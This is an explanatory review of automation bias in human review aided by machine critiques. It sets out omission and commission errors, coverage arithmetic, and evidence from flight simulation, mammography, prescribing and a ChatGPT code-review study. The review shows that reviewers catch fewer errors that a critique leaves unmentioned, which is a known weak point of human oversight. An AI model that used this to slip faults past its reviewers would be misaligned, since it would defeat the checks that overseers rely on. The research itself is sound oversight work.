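# Automation bias in human review: do people who read a machine critique catch what it misses?

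## What can go wrong when a person reviews with a machine critique, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, and to check less because of it. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots, and researchers have since looked for it in radiology, data annotation and work with chatbots. It matters wherever a machine gives an opinion on a piece of work and a person then approves or rejects that work. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk applications. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes one hope behind such rules, which is that a person and a system deciding together should do better than either would alone, an outcome researchers call complementarity. The same hope is also behind scalable oversight, the research on how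 people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check.

For example, a programmer may have to approve a change to an online shop's code after an AI reviewer has posted two comments on it. The first correctly identifies a crash at checkout when the basket is empty. The second is a false alarm about an attacker inserting commands into a database query, which can't happen because an earlier function already cleans the input. The change also contains a rounding error in the currency conversion, which the AI missed.

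The two comments form a critique, which is a machine's statement of what is or is not wrong with a piece of work, given to the person who must judge it. The programmer is the reviewer, who reads the critique and makes the final judgment. An unaided reviewer is a comparable programmer who judges the same change without the critique. The crash is a mentioned error, and the rounding mistake is an unmentioned error. Coverage is the share of real errors that the critique mentions, here one of two. The warning about the query is a false objection, which is a claim in the critique that a fault exists when it does not.

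If the programmer approves the change with the rounding mistake because the AI did not flag it, she makes an omission error. If she orders a rewrite of a good query on the AI's advice, she makes a commission error, which means following machine advice that is wrong. Accepting a machine's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right, for example if she dismisses the comment about the empty basket because the AI's last ten comments were trivial.

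Omission and commission errors are a little harder to tell apart when an AI system writes in sentences. A critique can leave out the currency conversion, or it can contain the line "I found no arithmetic problems". A reviewer who trusts that line makes a commission error, because they follow wrong advice, but the result is a rounding bug in the shop, just as if the AI had written nothing. Anchoring, in which a value or view seen beforehand pulls a judgment towards it, can also cause any of these errors. It is one reason for commit-first review, in which the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the critique.

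### Where the concept comes from

The aviation industry automated its cockpits partly because so many accidents traced back to human error. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of work with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka raised the possibility that decision aids might create new kinds of human error more than they remove it. Mosier and colleagues had introduced the phrase "automation bias" in a study of pilots in a simulated flight, where they observed both omission and commission errors, according to *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009). In a 1996 chapter, Mosier and Skitka described the bias as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, the pilot takes a mental shortcut, treating the absence of a warning as a substitute for reading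 the gauges.

Skitka defines the two errors strictly. In an omission error, the person misses a problem *because* the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's directive without verifying it, or despite contrary signs from other sources. If a programmer would have overlooked the rounding mistake anyway, the AI did not cause the oversight, but nobody can tell that by watching one programmer at work. Researchers need to compare people who have an aid with people who don't. Skitka's group did this by giving students in a flight simulation the same unannounced events with and without a monitoring aid.

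Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced a second set of terms. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without regard for how it affects the performance of the people who work with it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give real examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

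Alberdi and colleagues also distinguish compliance from reliance, following the human-factors researcher Meyer. Compliance means acting when a warning system gives a warning. Reliance, in this narrow sense, means taking no action because the system indicates that all is well. Undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. The distinction is useful for critiques because a reviewer could easily avoid one kind of error and still make the other. For example, she might scrutinise every comment the AI posts but never read the lines it didn't comment on.

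Terms such as "over-reliance" and "complacency" suggest a lazy operator, which the evidence may not justify. Alberdi and colleagues argue that this picture leads designers to the wrong remedies. In their study of computer aids for reading mammograms (breast X-rays), they found errors typical of automation bias, but some users reported mistrusting the tool. It seems safer to use the terms to describe patterns of error, without assuming anything about the reviewer's state of mind.

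The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It cites older evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that people both overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. It also cites newer evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions, but the report says access to data on how people use AI systems in practice is limited. After thirty years of research, there is little doubt that the bias exists, but how large it is in a given review, and whether it outweighs the benefit of the critique, still has to be measured.

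### Counting what a review catches

Suppose that a piece of work contains a number of real errors and that the experimenter has a complete list of them. The critique mentions a share c of these errors, its coverage. Let a be the share of the mentioned errors that the reviewer accepts, and let r be the share of the unmentioned errors that the reviewer catches with the critique in hand. The reviewer's total catch is then

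aided catch = c·a + (1 − c)·r

Now let b be the share of those same unmentioned errors that unaided reviewers catch. The difference

harm to unmentioned errors = b − r

is positive when people with the critique overlook things they would otherwise have found. Nothing forces it to be positive. A critique that deals with the routine faults might leave the reviewer more time for the rest, and then r would exceed b.

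There is also the machine by itself to consider. Someone who acted on every objection in the critique, and looked no further, would catch exactly c. Subtracting c from the aided catch gives

gain over the critic alone = (1 − c)·r − c·(1 − a)

In words, this is what the reviewer finds beyond the critique, minus what she throws away by rejecting objections that were right.

The approach has a forerunner in Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, who modelled a radiologist reading mammograms with a tool that marks suspicious spots. They split the reader's chance of missing a cancer into two parts, one for the cases where the machine succeeded and one for the cases where it failed:

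P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | machine succeeds)·P(machine succeeds) + P(reader fails | machine fails)·P(machine fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". Subtracting both sides from one and writing c for the machine's chance of success gives the formula for the aided catch.

In an invented example, some code contains 100 errors and the critique mentions 60 of them. Without the critique, reviewers catch 50% of those 60 and 30% of the other 40. With it, they accept 90% of the 60 it mentions and catch 15% of the 40 it misses.

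| Who judges the code | Caught among the 60 mentioned errors | Caught among the 40 unmentioned errors | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewers | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Critic alone, every objection accepted | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Reviewers with the critique | 54 | 6 | 60 |

Reviewers with the critique catch 60 errors, against 42 for unaided reviewers, but they do worse on the errors the critique doesn't mention. They catch 15% of those, half the unaided rate of 30%, so the harm to unmentioned errors is 15 percentage points. Their gain over the critic alone is 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.10, which is zero. By this measure, the company would have done as well by fixing whatever the AI listed, without using reviewers.

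A critique can therefore help overall and still make reviewers miss errors they would have caught alone. If m is the share of the mentioned errors that unaided reviewers would have caught (50% in the example), the gain over unaided review is c·(a − m) − (1 − c)·(b − r). In the example, reviewers catch 24 more of the errors the critique mentions and 6 fewer of those it doesn't, for a net gain of 18. A reviewer who accepted every true objection and searched for the remaining 40 errors as well as an unaided person does would have caught 60 + 12 = 72. The actual total is 12 lower, half because reviewers rejected good advice and half because they searched less well.

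High coverage makes it harder for the reviewer to improve on the critic. She beats the critic alone only if r, the share she catches of what the critique missed, is larger than c·(1 − a)/(1 − c). At 60% coverage and 90% acceptance the threshold is 15%, which she just meets. At 90% coverage and the same acceptance it rises to 90%, because she has few missed flaws left to find and many true objections she could wrongly reject. If she accepts 98% of the true objections, the threshold drops to 18%. With a very thorough critic, then, the reviewer's effect on the catch depends mostly on how often she rejects true objections.

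Strigini and colleagues point out two limits of this kind of arithmetic. First, improving the machine cannot reduce the reader's failure rate below the rate on cases the machine got right. In the present terms, even a critique that mentions everything leaves the catch at a. Second, the quantities may change as the machine improves. As coverage rises, r may fall because reviewers come to expect that nothing remains to be found. The formulas therefore describe a completed review much better than they predict the results of one with a better machine.

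Measuring coverage takes some judgment. In an experiment on labelling clinical text, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), the system suggested 76% of the text spans in the expert reference set, but only 81% of those suggestions had both the right span and the right label. Coverage was about 62% if only fully correct suggestions count. In code review, an AI comment can similarly point at the right line but describe the wrong fault, so whoever scores the experiment has to decide in advance whether that error counts as mentioned.

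### Comparing on the same errors

The wording "those same unmentioned errors" in the definition of b matters because errors that a machine misses are often hard for people as well. Both may miss a bug caused by the interaction of two distant files, or a tumour that barely shows on the film. So reviewers will tend to do badly on unmentioned errors even if the critique doesn't influence them.

In the invented example, unaided reviewers catch 42% of all errors, and reviewers with the critique catch 15% of the errors it doesn't mention. The 27-point gap between these rates overstates the harm because they cover different sets of errors. Unaided reviewers catch only 30% of the unmentioned errors, so the true harm is 15 points. Comparing mentioned with unmentioned errors within the aided group is also misleading. A reviewer who never opened the critique would catch 50% of the mentioned errors and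 30% of the unmentioned ones, and an experimenter with only those two figures might wrongly conclude that the critique had made her miss errors.

Strigini and colleagues illustrated the effect with hypothetical but realistic figures for mammography. In their imagined trial, 80% of the cancers are easy cases and 20% are difficult. The machine misses 7% of the easy cases and 41% of the difficult ones.

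| | Reader fails when the machine fails | Reader fails when the machine succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 18% | 14% | 4 points |
| Difficult cases | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

When the two classes are combined, the difficult cases, a fifth of the total, make up about 59% of the machine's misses. The reader fails on roughly 61% of the cases the machine missed and 18% of those it caught, a gap of 43 points. The gaps within the two classes, weighted by how common each class is, average only 13 points. The other 30 points come from mixing easy and difficult cases. Strigini and colleagues warn that each class may also contain a mix of easier and harder cases, so a reader's apparent reliance on the machine may only reflect that both do worse on the same cases.

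Even with the effect of difficulty removed, the gap would not measure the harm. It compares how readers perform when the machine fails with how they perform when it succeeds, which corresponds to a − r. Strigini and colleagues note that a person who gets wrong advice may perform differently from one who gets none. Readers who had learned to ignore the tool entirely would show no gap, but could still do worse than unaided readers if the marks on the film distracted them. Measuring b requires unaided people to review the same cases.

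If the cases the machine misses are easy for people, b is high, and the pair has a real chance of doing better than either alone. Reliability engineers call this diversity, and it affects which improvements to the machine help most. In the same figures, adjusted to a realistic mix of 90% easy and 10% difficult cases, a tenfold cut in the machine's misses on easy cases lowers the overall rate of missed cancers only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same cut on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%, because the reader's success depends most on the machine's in those cases.

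An experimenter can deal with the problem in two ways. The more direct way is to run the critique first, sort the errors into those it mentions and those it doesn't, and then score aided and unaided reviewers on each list. The other is to write the critique by hand and choose at random which errors it leaves out. This breaks the link between what the machine misses and what people find hard, but it is less realistic because a real system's omissions are not random.

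Comparing people's work before and after they get the aid can also mislead, because the second batch of work may differ from the first. In the clinical-text experiment, annotators without suggestions improved by an average of 4% from the first stage to the second, which suggests the later texts may have been slightly easier. Annotators with suggestions dropped by 12%. Without the group that got no suggestions, an experimenter would have underestimated the decline.

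### False objections

Every objection in the example so far was correct. Real critiques also contain false objections, and the reviewer's second job is to reject them. A count of errors caught doesn't measure how well the reviewer does this, so it makes the critic alone look better than it is.

Suppose the critique in the example lists 30 false objections as well as its 60 true ones. Acting on all of them would mean 90 changes to the code, a third of them pointless and some perhaps harmful. If the reviewers reject 20 of the false objections and add no false ones of their own, they end with 60 real errors caught and 10 false objections. That makes 86% of their objections justified, compared with 67% for the critic alone. The reviewers catch the same number of errors as the critic, but they are clearly worth having because they remove most of its false objections.

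A reviewer who trusts the AI less will reject more of its false objections but also more of its true ones, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures, presented as the output of an AI, against tables from company reports, and measured two error rates separately. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that a person accepts as correct, and overcorrection is the share of correct suggestions that a person marks as wrong. Participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher than that of participants without this requirement (68% against 66%), but a regression with further controls found no difference.

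Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of automation bias. They accurately report that people let wrong figures stand, but that is only half of the result. Every participant also saw suggestions, so there is no unaided group for comparison. When the suggested figure contained a slip, such as two confused digits, people caught it 82% of the time. When spotting the mistake required understanding the accounting rules, they caught it 31% of the time. They may have trusted the AI too much on the harder items, or they might have got the rules wrong even without it. Beck and colleagues lean towards real difficulty as the explanation for the tables with the lowest scores, which seems right, but without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the 69% failure rate was due to the suggestions.

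False objections also tend to make people ignore true ones. Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignored how rare the condition was. Suppose one code change in a hundred has a serious flaw, and an AI flags nine in ten flawed changes and one in ten sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it flags 9 flawed and 99 sound, so eleven in twelve warnings are false. Programmers who start to ignore such a tool are behaving sensibly, even though each true warning they skip counts as under-reliance.

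Commission errors have no exact counterpart among unaided people because, as Skitka noted, they are only logically possible when there is an aid to follow. An experimenter can still measure how often unaided reviewers object to the same sound code. If a fifth of them do, and a larger share of aided reviewers accept the critique's false objection, only the difference counts against the critique.

### Three comparisons

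To determine whether a critique helps, a study therefore has to measure three conditions on the same work: the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. Comparing the combined result with the person's shows how much the critique helps the reviewer, while comparing it with the machine's shows how much the reviewer adds. Complementarity requires the combination to outperform both the person and the machine alone.

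People tend to forget to compare assisted review with the machine alone, perhaps because nobody intends to let the machine decide. But developers often build these systems to outperform human experts, and Sterz and colleagues note the irony that the same experts then supervise them. If the critic already outperforms the reviewer, assisted review can beat unaided review and still do worse than the critic alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) built their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, around this point. According to MIT Sloan, they drew 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that evaluated people alone, AI alone and the two combined.

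The three totals, 42, 60 and 60 in the invented example, don't show that reviewers lost half of their own finds among the unmentioned errors. Seeing that loss requires counting mentioned and unmentioned errors separately. Averages over people can hide just as much. An average harm of zero can mean that a critique affects nobody, or that it helps half the reviewers and hurts the other half by the same amount. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both with and without computer support, on the grounds that common methods of assessment may miss the harm an aid does. Earlier work had found such aids helpful or neutral on average. Alberdi and colleagues, drawing on their mammography research, report that the aid reduced errors for some readers on some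 cases and increased them for other readers or other cases.

Results also depend on how closely the test resembles the job. Fewer than 1% of the women in a breast-screening programme have cancer, and a trial with that proportion would take too long, so researchers include many more cancers. Strigini and colleagues caution that this may change how readers behave. Similarly, a programmer who knows that an experimenter has planted bugs will probably search harder than she does in ordinary work, when most changes are fine and the AI is usually right. That would raise both r and b, and it is unclear which would rise more.

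## Do reviewers find the errors that the critique leaves out?

In experiments on flight monitoring, mammography and prescribing, people who had a machine's output found fewer of the errors the machine missed than people who worked without it. The reduction ranged from about a third to a little over half. Nearly all of this evidence concerns alarms, alerts and marks on images, and much of it is from systems from around 2000. The closest test of a written critique is a code-review experiment from 2024. Its results also suggest a loss, but it doesn't measure the loss directly.

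### Events that a monitoring aid did not announce

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. For half of the students, a program announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka told this group that the program could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

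Each student faced 100 events. The program correctly announced 88 of them, gave a wrong instruction on six and did not announce the other six. Students with the program missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). So b, the share of unmentioned errors that unaided people catch, was 97%, and r, the share that people with the machine's output catch, was 59%, which makes the harm 38 percentage points.

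The discussion in Skitka's report gives r as 65%, which doesn't match her average. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the published paper, also gives a miss rate of 41%. It gives 65% as the rate at which students obeyed false prompts, so the 65% in the report's discussion is probably a mistake.

Difficulty can't explain the gap, because both groups faced the same six events. But the events were easy to notice, and people who notice almost everything on their own have a lot of room to do worse. Skitka also scored generously, counting any button press as a catch, even the wrong button, so the 97% measures how often students noticed an event, not how often they responded correctly. Of the 88 events that the program announced to the other group, unaided students responded correctly to only about 72, or 82%.

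The students with the program expected it to miss some events. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still overlooked two in five of the events it missed.

Students without the program outperformed those with it, as the abstract of the published paper reports, but only on the events where the program failed. Over the whole session, according to Skitka's report, students with the program did slightly better, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because it helped them with the many events it announced.

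In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do a shorter version of the task, alone or in pairs. They missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, or 31%. Everyone had the program, so this experiment measures only r, which was 69%. If b was again close to 97%, the harm was nearly 30 points, but the 97% comes from different students in a longer session.

### Cancers that the computer did not mark

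Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that look abnormal, and a human reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied one such tool, R2 ImageChecker, in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Readers in an earlier British trial of the tool had caught about as many cancers with its marks as without them. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the tool had missed, too few to show how readers dealt with them.

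Alberdi's team therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases that deliberately over-represented the tool's failures. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the tool had missed 20 of these cancers. It had placed no marks on nine of those 20 cases and had marked only the wrong areas on the other eleven. Twenty film readers, all active in breast screening, judged the set with the tool's output in front of them. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% for readers who used the tool in the earlier trial.

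The team had not planned a comparison group because they only wanted to estimate how often readers fail when the machine fails. But the low result could mean either that the tool had misled the readers or that the cases were very hard, so the team asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the tool. Those readers recalled 46% of the women whose cancers the tool had left unmarked, compared with 21% for the readers who had the tool. For the cancers with marks in the wrong place, the figures were 66% without the tool and 53% with it. Across all 20 missed cancers, b is about 57% and r about 39%, a harm of 18 points.

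Six senior readers reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was, and the team concluded from their comments that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, readers caught 54% of the unmarked cancers unaided and 33% with the tool. The gap shrinks only from 25 points to 21, so invisible cancers explain little of it.

The lack of random assignment is a bigger problem, because the unaided group seems to have been readier to recall anyone. Readers with the tool also did worse on the cancers it had marked correctly, where it should have helped them. They recalled 81% of these, against 90% for the unaided group, although the difference was not statistically significant. Readers with the tool also recalled fewer healthy women. All 20 of them missed two of the cancers that the senior readers thought invisible, but six unaided readers recalled one of these and four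 recalled the other.

If the nine-point shortfall on correctly marked cancers reflects a difference between the two groups rather than an effect of the tool, it should be subtracted from the other gaps. That would leave about 16 of the 25 points for unmarked cancers, but only 4 of the 13 for cancers with misplaced marks. The evidence of harm is therefore fairly good for missing marks but weak for misplaced ones. Qualifications don't seem to explain the difference between the groups, since 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

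The readers had also learned to use the tool in the earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers. In the new set it missed 67%, and nobody warned them. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. So the experiment shows what happens when a tool that people have come to trust gets worse without their knowing. The harm might be smaller if they had had time to learn the tool's failures.

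A larger American study used 341 ordinary screening mammograms, chosen from more than 56,000 taken between 1996 and 1998 (Patient Care Online, *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*). According to Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006), radiologists caught as many cancers with CAD as without it. But when CAD left a visible lesion unmarked, radiologists using it were less likely to recommend further evaluation than when they read without it. Since the comparison concerns the same lesions, it is evidence that b − r was above zero. The radiologists also recommended further evaluation for about 30 fewer women in every thousand when they used CAD, so, as in the British experiment, part of the loss may come from a general tendency to recall fewer people.

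False marks may add to the harm. In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) tested one radiologist on 120 mammograms containing 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. In one round the images had no marks. In the other four, marks covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologist had to ignore the marked areas and report anything suspicious elsewhere.

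The radiologist found 76% of the abnormalities when there were no marks, and between 43% and 60% of the unmarked abnormalities when there were marks. If the 76% covers every abnormality, and not only those that later went unmarked, some of this drop may be because the unmarked ones were harder to find. The radiologist also found fewer unmarked abnormalities when there were more false marks. Differences in difficulty are less likely to explain this result, because adding false marks need not change which abnormalities lack a true mark.

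Poller and colleagues warn that a poor system could leave radiologists worse off overall. Suppose a radiologist finds 76% of abnormalities without the system. If the system marks half of all abnormalities, and she then finds every marked one but only 43% of the rest, her overall detection rate falls to 71.5%.

In laboratory experiments, researchers can choose which targets to leave unmarked. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, pasted images of real tumours onto healthy mammograms and trained students to look for them. In each condition the students saw 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a tumour. Of these tumours, 60 were marked correctly, 20 had a mark in the wrong place and 20 had no mark, regardless of how visible the tumour was.

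Every condition of that experiment had marks available, so it measures only r. Earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues did include a condition without marks, and she reports that correct marks improved detection and that misses rose greatly when the mark was absent or in the wrong place. *The message matters*, a later paper in this line of research, states explicitly that misses in these cases are more frequent than with no CAD at all. That puts b − r above zero for novices, with the effect of difficulty largely removed.

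### A missing alert and a false one together

Software for prescribing medicines often shows an alert when a doctor enters something dangerous. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when the alert is missing. The researchers recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees and gave each nine invented patients. For each patient, the student had to enter a list of three or eight medicines into a simulated prescribing system. One medicine on every list was unsafe for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

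For three of the patients, the system had no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, it correctly flagged the unsafe medicine. For the remaining three, it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one. Lyell's team assigned patients to these conditions at random for each student, so the errors without an alert were no harder than the rest. The students could look up any medicine in a standard reference work and were told to double-check the alerts against it.

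Students missed 49% of the errors when they worked without alerts. When they worked with alerts, they missed 8% of the errors that were correctly flagged and 78% of those that were not flagged. So b was 51% and r was 22%, a harm of 29 points. The harm was similar for short lists (33 points), short lists with an interruption (25) and long lists (27). Of these experiments, this one gives the strongest evidence that a machine's output causes people to miss errors, because the same people worked with and without alerts and the errors were randomly assigned to conditions.

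However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the missing alert from that of the false one. A student who removed a safe medicine because of the false alert might have thought she had fixed the list's problem. Each list contained exactly one error, and a correct alert always pointed to exactly one medicine, so she had some reason to stop there. The 29 points therefore measure the harm from a system that misses an error and flags a safe medicine instead. In addition, the students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate and only occasionally wrong, but the system failed for half of the patients for whom it gave any.

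The harm in percentage points depends partly on how many errors people would have found alone. The last column of this table divides the harm by b to give the share of those errors that people missed when they had the critique.

| Experiment | Errors the machine missed | Found without the machine (b) | Found with it (r) | Harm (b − r) | Share of own finds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Unannounced flight events | 97% | 59% | 38 points | 39% |
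| Alberdi and colleagues | Cancers with marks in the wrong place | 66% | 53% | 13 points | 20% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Cancers without marks | 46% | 21% | 25 points | 54% |
| Lyell and colleagues | Prescribing errors, with a false alert elsewhere | 51% | 22% | 29 points | 56% |

The flight simulation shows the largest harm in points, but the students there still found a larger share of what they would have found unaided than the film readers did with unmarked cancers or the medical students did with prescriptions. One possible reason is that a needle in a red zone is hard to overlook, even at a glance. A faint tumour or a drug interaction takes some effort to find, and a person can easily stop looking before finding it.

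### Code review with a ChatGPT critique

A written critique gives reasons and may list a dozen faults at once, so results from alarms and marks may not carry over. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested critiques of this kind in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. Twenty-nine developers, with 11 years of programming experience on average, wrote 72 reviews of six small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list, each in a Java and a Python version. The researchers had planted 48 issues in them, avoiding bugs that were very easy to spot, such as those that crash the program. About seven in ten of the issues were problems of structure, documentation or efficiency, and the others were faults in what the code did.

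The developers wrote a third of the reviews entirely by hand. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which then ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The review appeared as comments in their code editor, and they could keep, change or delete each one. For the last third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatic. It represented a future tool that finds everything important.

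The ChatGPT reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average, and their quality varied widely. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with the Python stopwatch program, which contained four planted issues, but listed 14 issues in the Java maze generator, which had one planted issue. It also missed serious faults, including a number converter's use of base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which need base 16.

| | By hand | From the ChatGPT review | From the full list |
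|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues named in the starting review | – | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time spent (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported the same share of the planted issues as those who worked by hand. They also reported about four more issues per review, but most were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. On average, they gave the planted issues 2.2, the other issues that people found by hand 1.8, and the other issues from ChatGPT 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments suggested explaining code that was already quite clear. The two raters often differed by a point but gave opposite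 ratings to only 5% of the issues.

The ChatGPT reviews didn't save time either. On average, developers took longer with a critique, probably because they had to check each comment against the code, but the differences were not statistically significant. Developers who started from ChatGPT's list were about as confident in their reviews as those who read the program unaided, again with no statistically significant differences. Their confidence was about equally justified, since both groups typically found half of the errors.

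### Did the developers lose issues they would have found?

Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing ChatGPT's review biased the developers, who found barely any planted issues beyond those it listed. The experiment shows a low r. Of every 100 planted issues, ChatGPT named about 42 and the final reviews contained about 50. If the developers kept all 42, they found only 8 of the other 58, or 14%. Overall, they kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. If they kept the same share of the planted ones, they found about 13 of the other 58, or 22%. These figures are rough because they combine an average with a median.

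The paper doesn't give b, because the 50% for developers working by hand covers all the planted issues, not just the ones ChatGPT missed. But developers found the same total with ChatGPT's list as without it, so if the list helped them find more of the issues it named, they must have found that many fewer of the others.

Suppose that developers working by hand found 25 of the 42 issues that ChatGPT named. To reach 50, they must have found 25 of the other 58, or 43%. With r at 22%, the harm would be 21 points. For the harm to be zero, they would have had to find 89% of the issues ChatGPT named and only 22% of those it missed. That could happen if it mostly caught obvious faults, but so large a gap seems unlikely among issues that the researchers had chosen not to be obvious.

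So b − r was probably above zero, but the experiment doesn't establish this. There were only 24 reviews in each condition, and the equal totals are uncertain. According to the paper's regression, starting from ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled a developer's odds of finding a planted issue. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small. But they have published their data and the ChatGPT reviews, so anyone could calculate b without recruiting new participants. They would take the planted issues that ChatGPT missed and count how many of them the developers found by hand.

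The locations of the comments also suggest a loss when developers start from an AI review. Individual reviews covered about as many lines of code in all three conditions, but developers working by hand differed more in which lines they chose. Together they commented on 484 distinct lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's reviews. In one Java program, three developers working by hand raised eight issues on lines that neither of the other two had mentioned, compared with three such issues for the three who started from ChatGPT's review. When a team assigns several reviewers to a change, the second is useful mainly for seeing what the first didn't. If they all start from the same AI review, the team may lose more coverage than any one reviewer does.

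The reviews that started from the full list are a reason for doubt. That list contained an average of four planted issues per program and nothing else. Developers who had it kept nearly all of the planted issues and added about 5.6 of their own. Developers working by hand reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted, so they found about as many issues outside the list as those who had it. The comparison is crude because it counts trivial and serious issues alike, and developers with the list may have spent longer on the code. Still, it suggests that a short, accurate critique need not stop a reviewer from searching further.

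Comments from human colleagues may even help reviewers. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which 85 programmers reviewed code with or without seeing existing review comments. The comments helped them find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

The effect of a stronger critic is hard to predict from this experiment. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a better model would leave fewer issues unmentioned. But developers who have seen such a model be right for months might also search less for the issues it misses. The participants could not form that habit because each did at most one review with ChatGPT's help, which is why Tufano and colleagues call for longer studies.

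A company could use its own records to study a longer period, for instance to check whether people write fewer comments once an AI reviews the code first. A fall in comments would be ambiguous, because the AI may have made the points that people used to make. To measure harm, the company would have to compare how often people caught the kinds of bug that the AI misses, with and without its review.

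## Why would a critique make unmentioned errors harder to see?

A programmer who reads two AI comments on a code change may miss the rounding mistake for several reasons. She may never have looked at the currency conversion because she assumed the AI had checked it. She may have stopped looking once she had fixed the crash. Or she may have noticed something odd and let it pass because the AI hadn't flagged it. These causes need different remedies. Alberdi and colleagues warn that a designer who removes one of them may see no benefit if another was causing most of the missed errors.

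Researchers have at least five explanations for why a critique would make unmentioned errors harder to see, but nearly all of the evidence for them comes from tasks other than reading a written critique.

### Saved effort

People may check less where they believe a machine has already checked. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, and on automation bias in decisions. Researchers had usually treated these problems separately, but their model explains both in terms of attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice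 with complacency, so complacency is the relevant problem when a critique doesn't mention an error.

Skitka's flight simulation fits this account well. A joystick task kept the students busy, and those with the monitoring program missed far more of the events it didn't announce than those without the program. Some of the other explanations don't fit this result. The students weren't working through a list of faults, so they couldn't have stopped looking after finding the first one. And when the program didn't announce an event, it didn't direct them to the wrong gauge.

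Alberdi and colleagues point out that spending less time on what a tool didn't flag can be reasonable, because users of a good tool correctly learn that no warning usually means no problem. They also cite Wickens and Dixon's argument that operators knowingly depend on an imperfect tool to save mental capacity for other work. Users may check less even if they don't trust the tool. People in groups often do less because they share responsibility, an effect psychologists call social loafing, and Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a tool could have the same effect.

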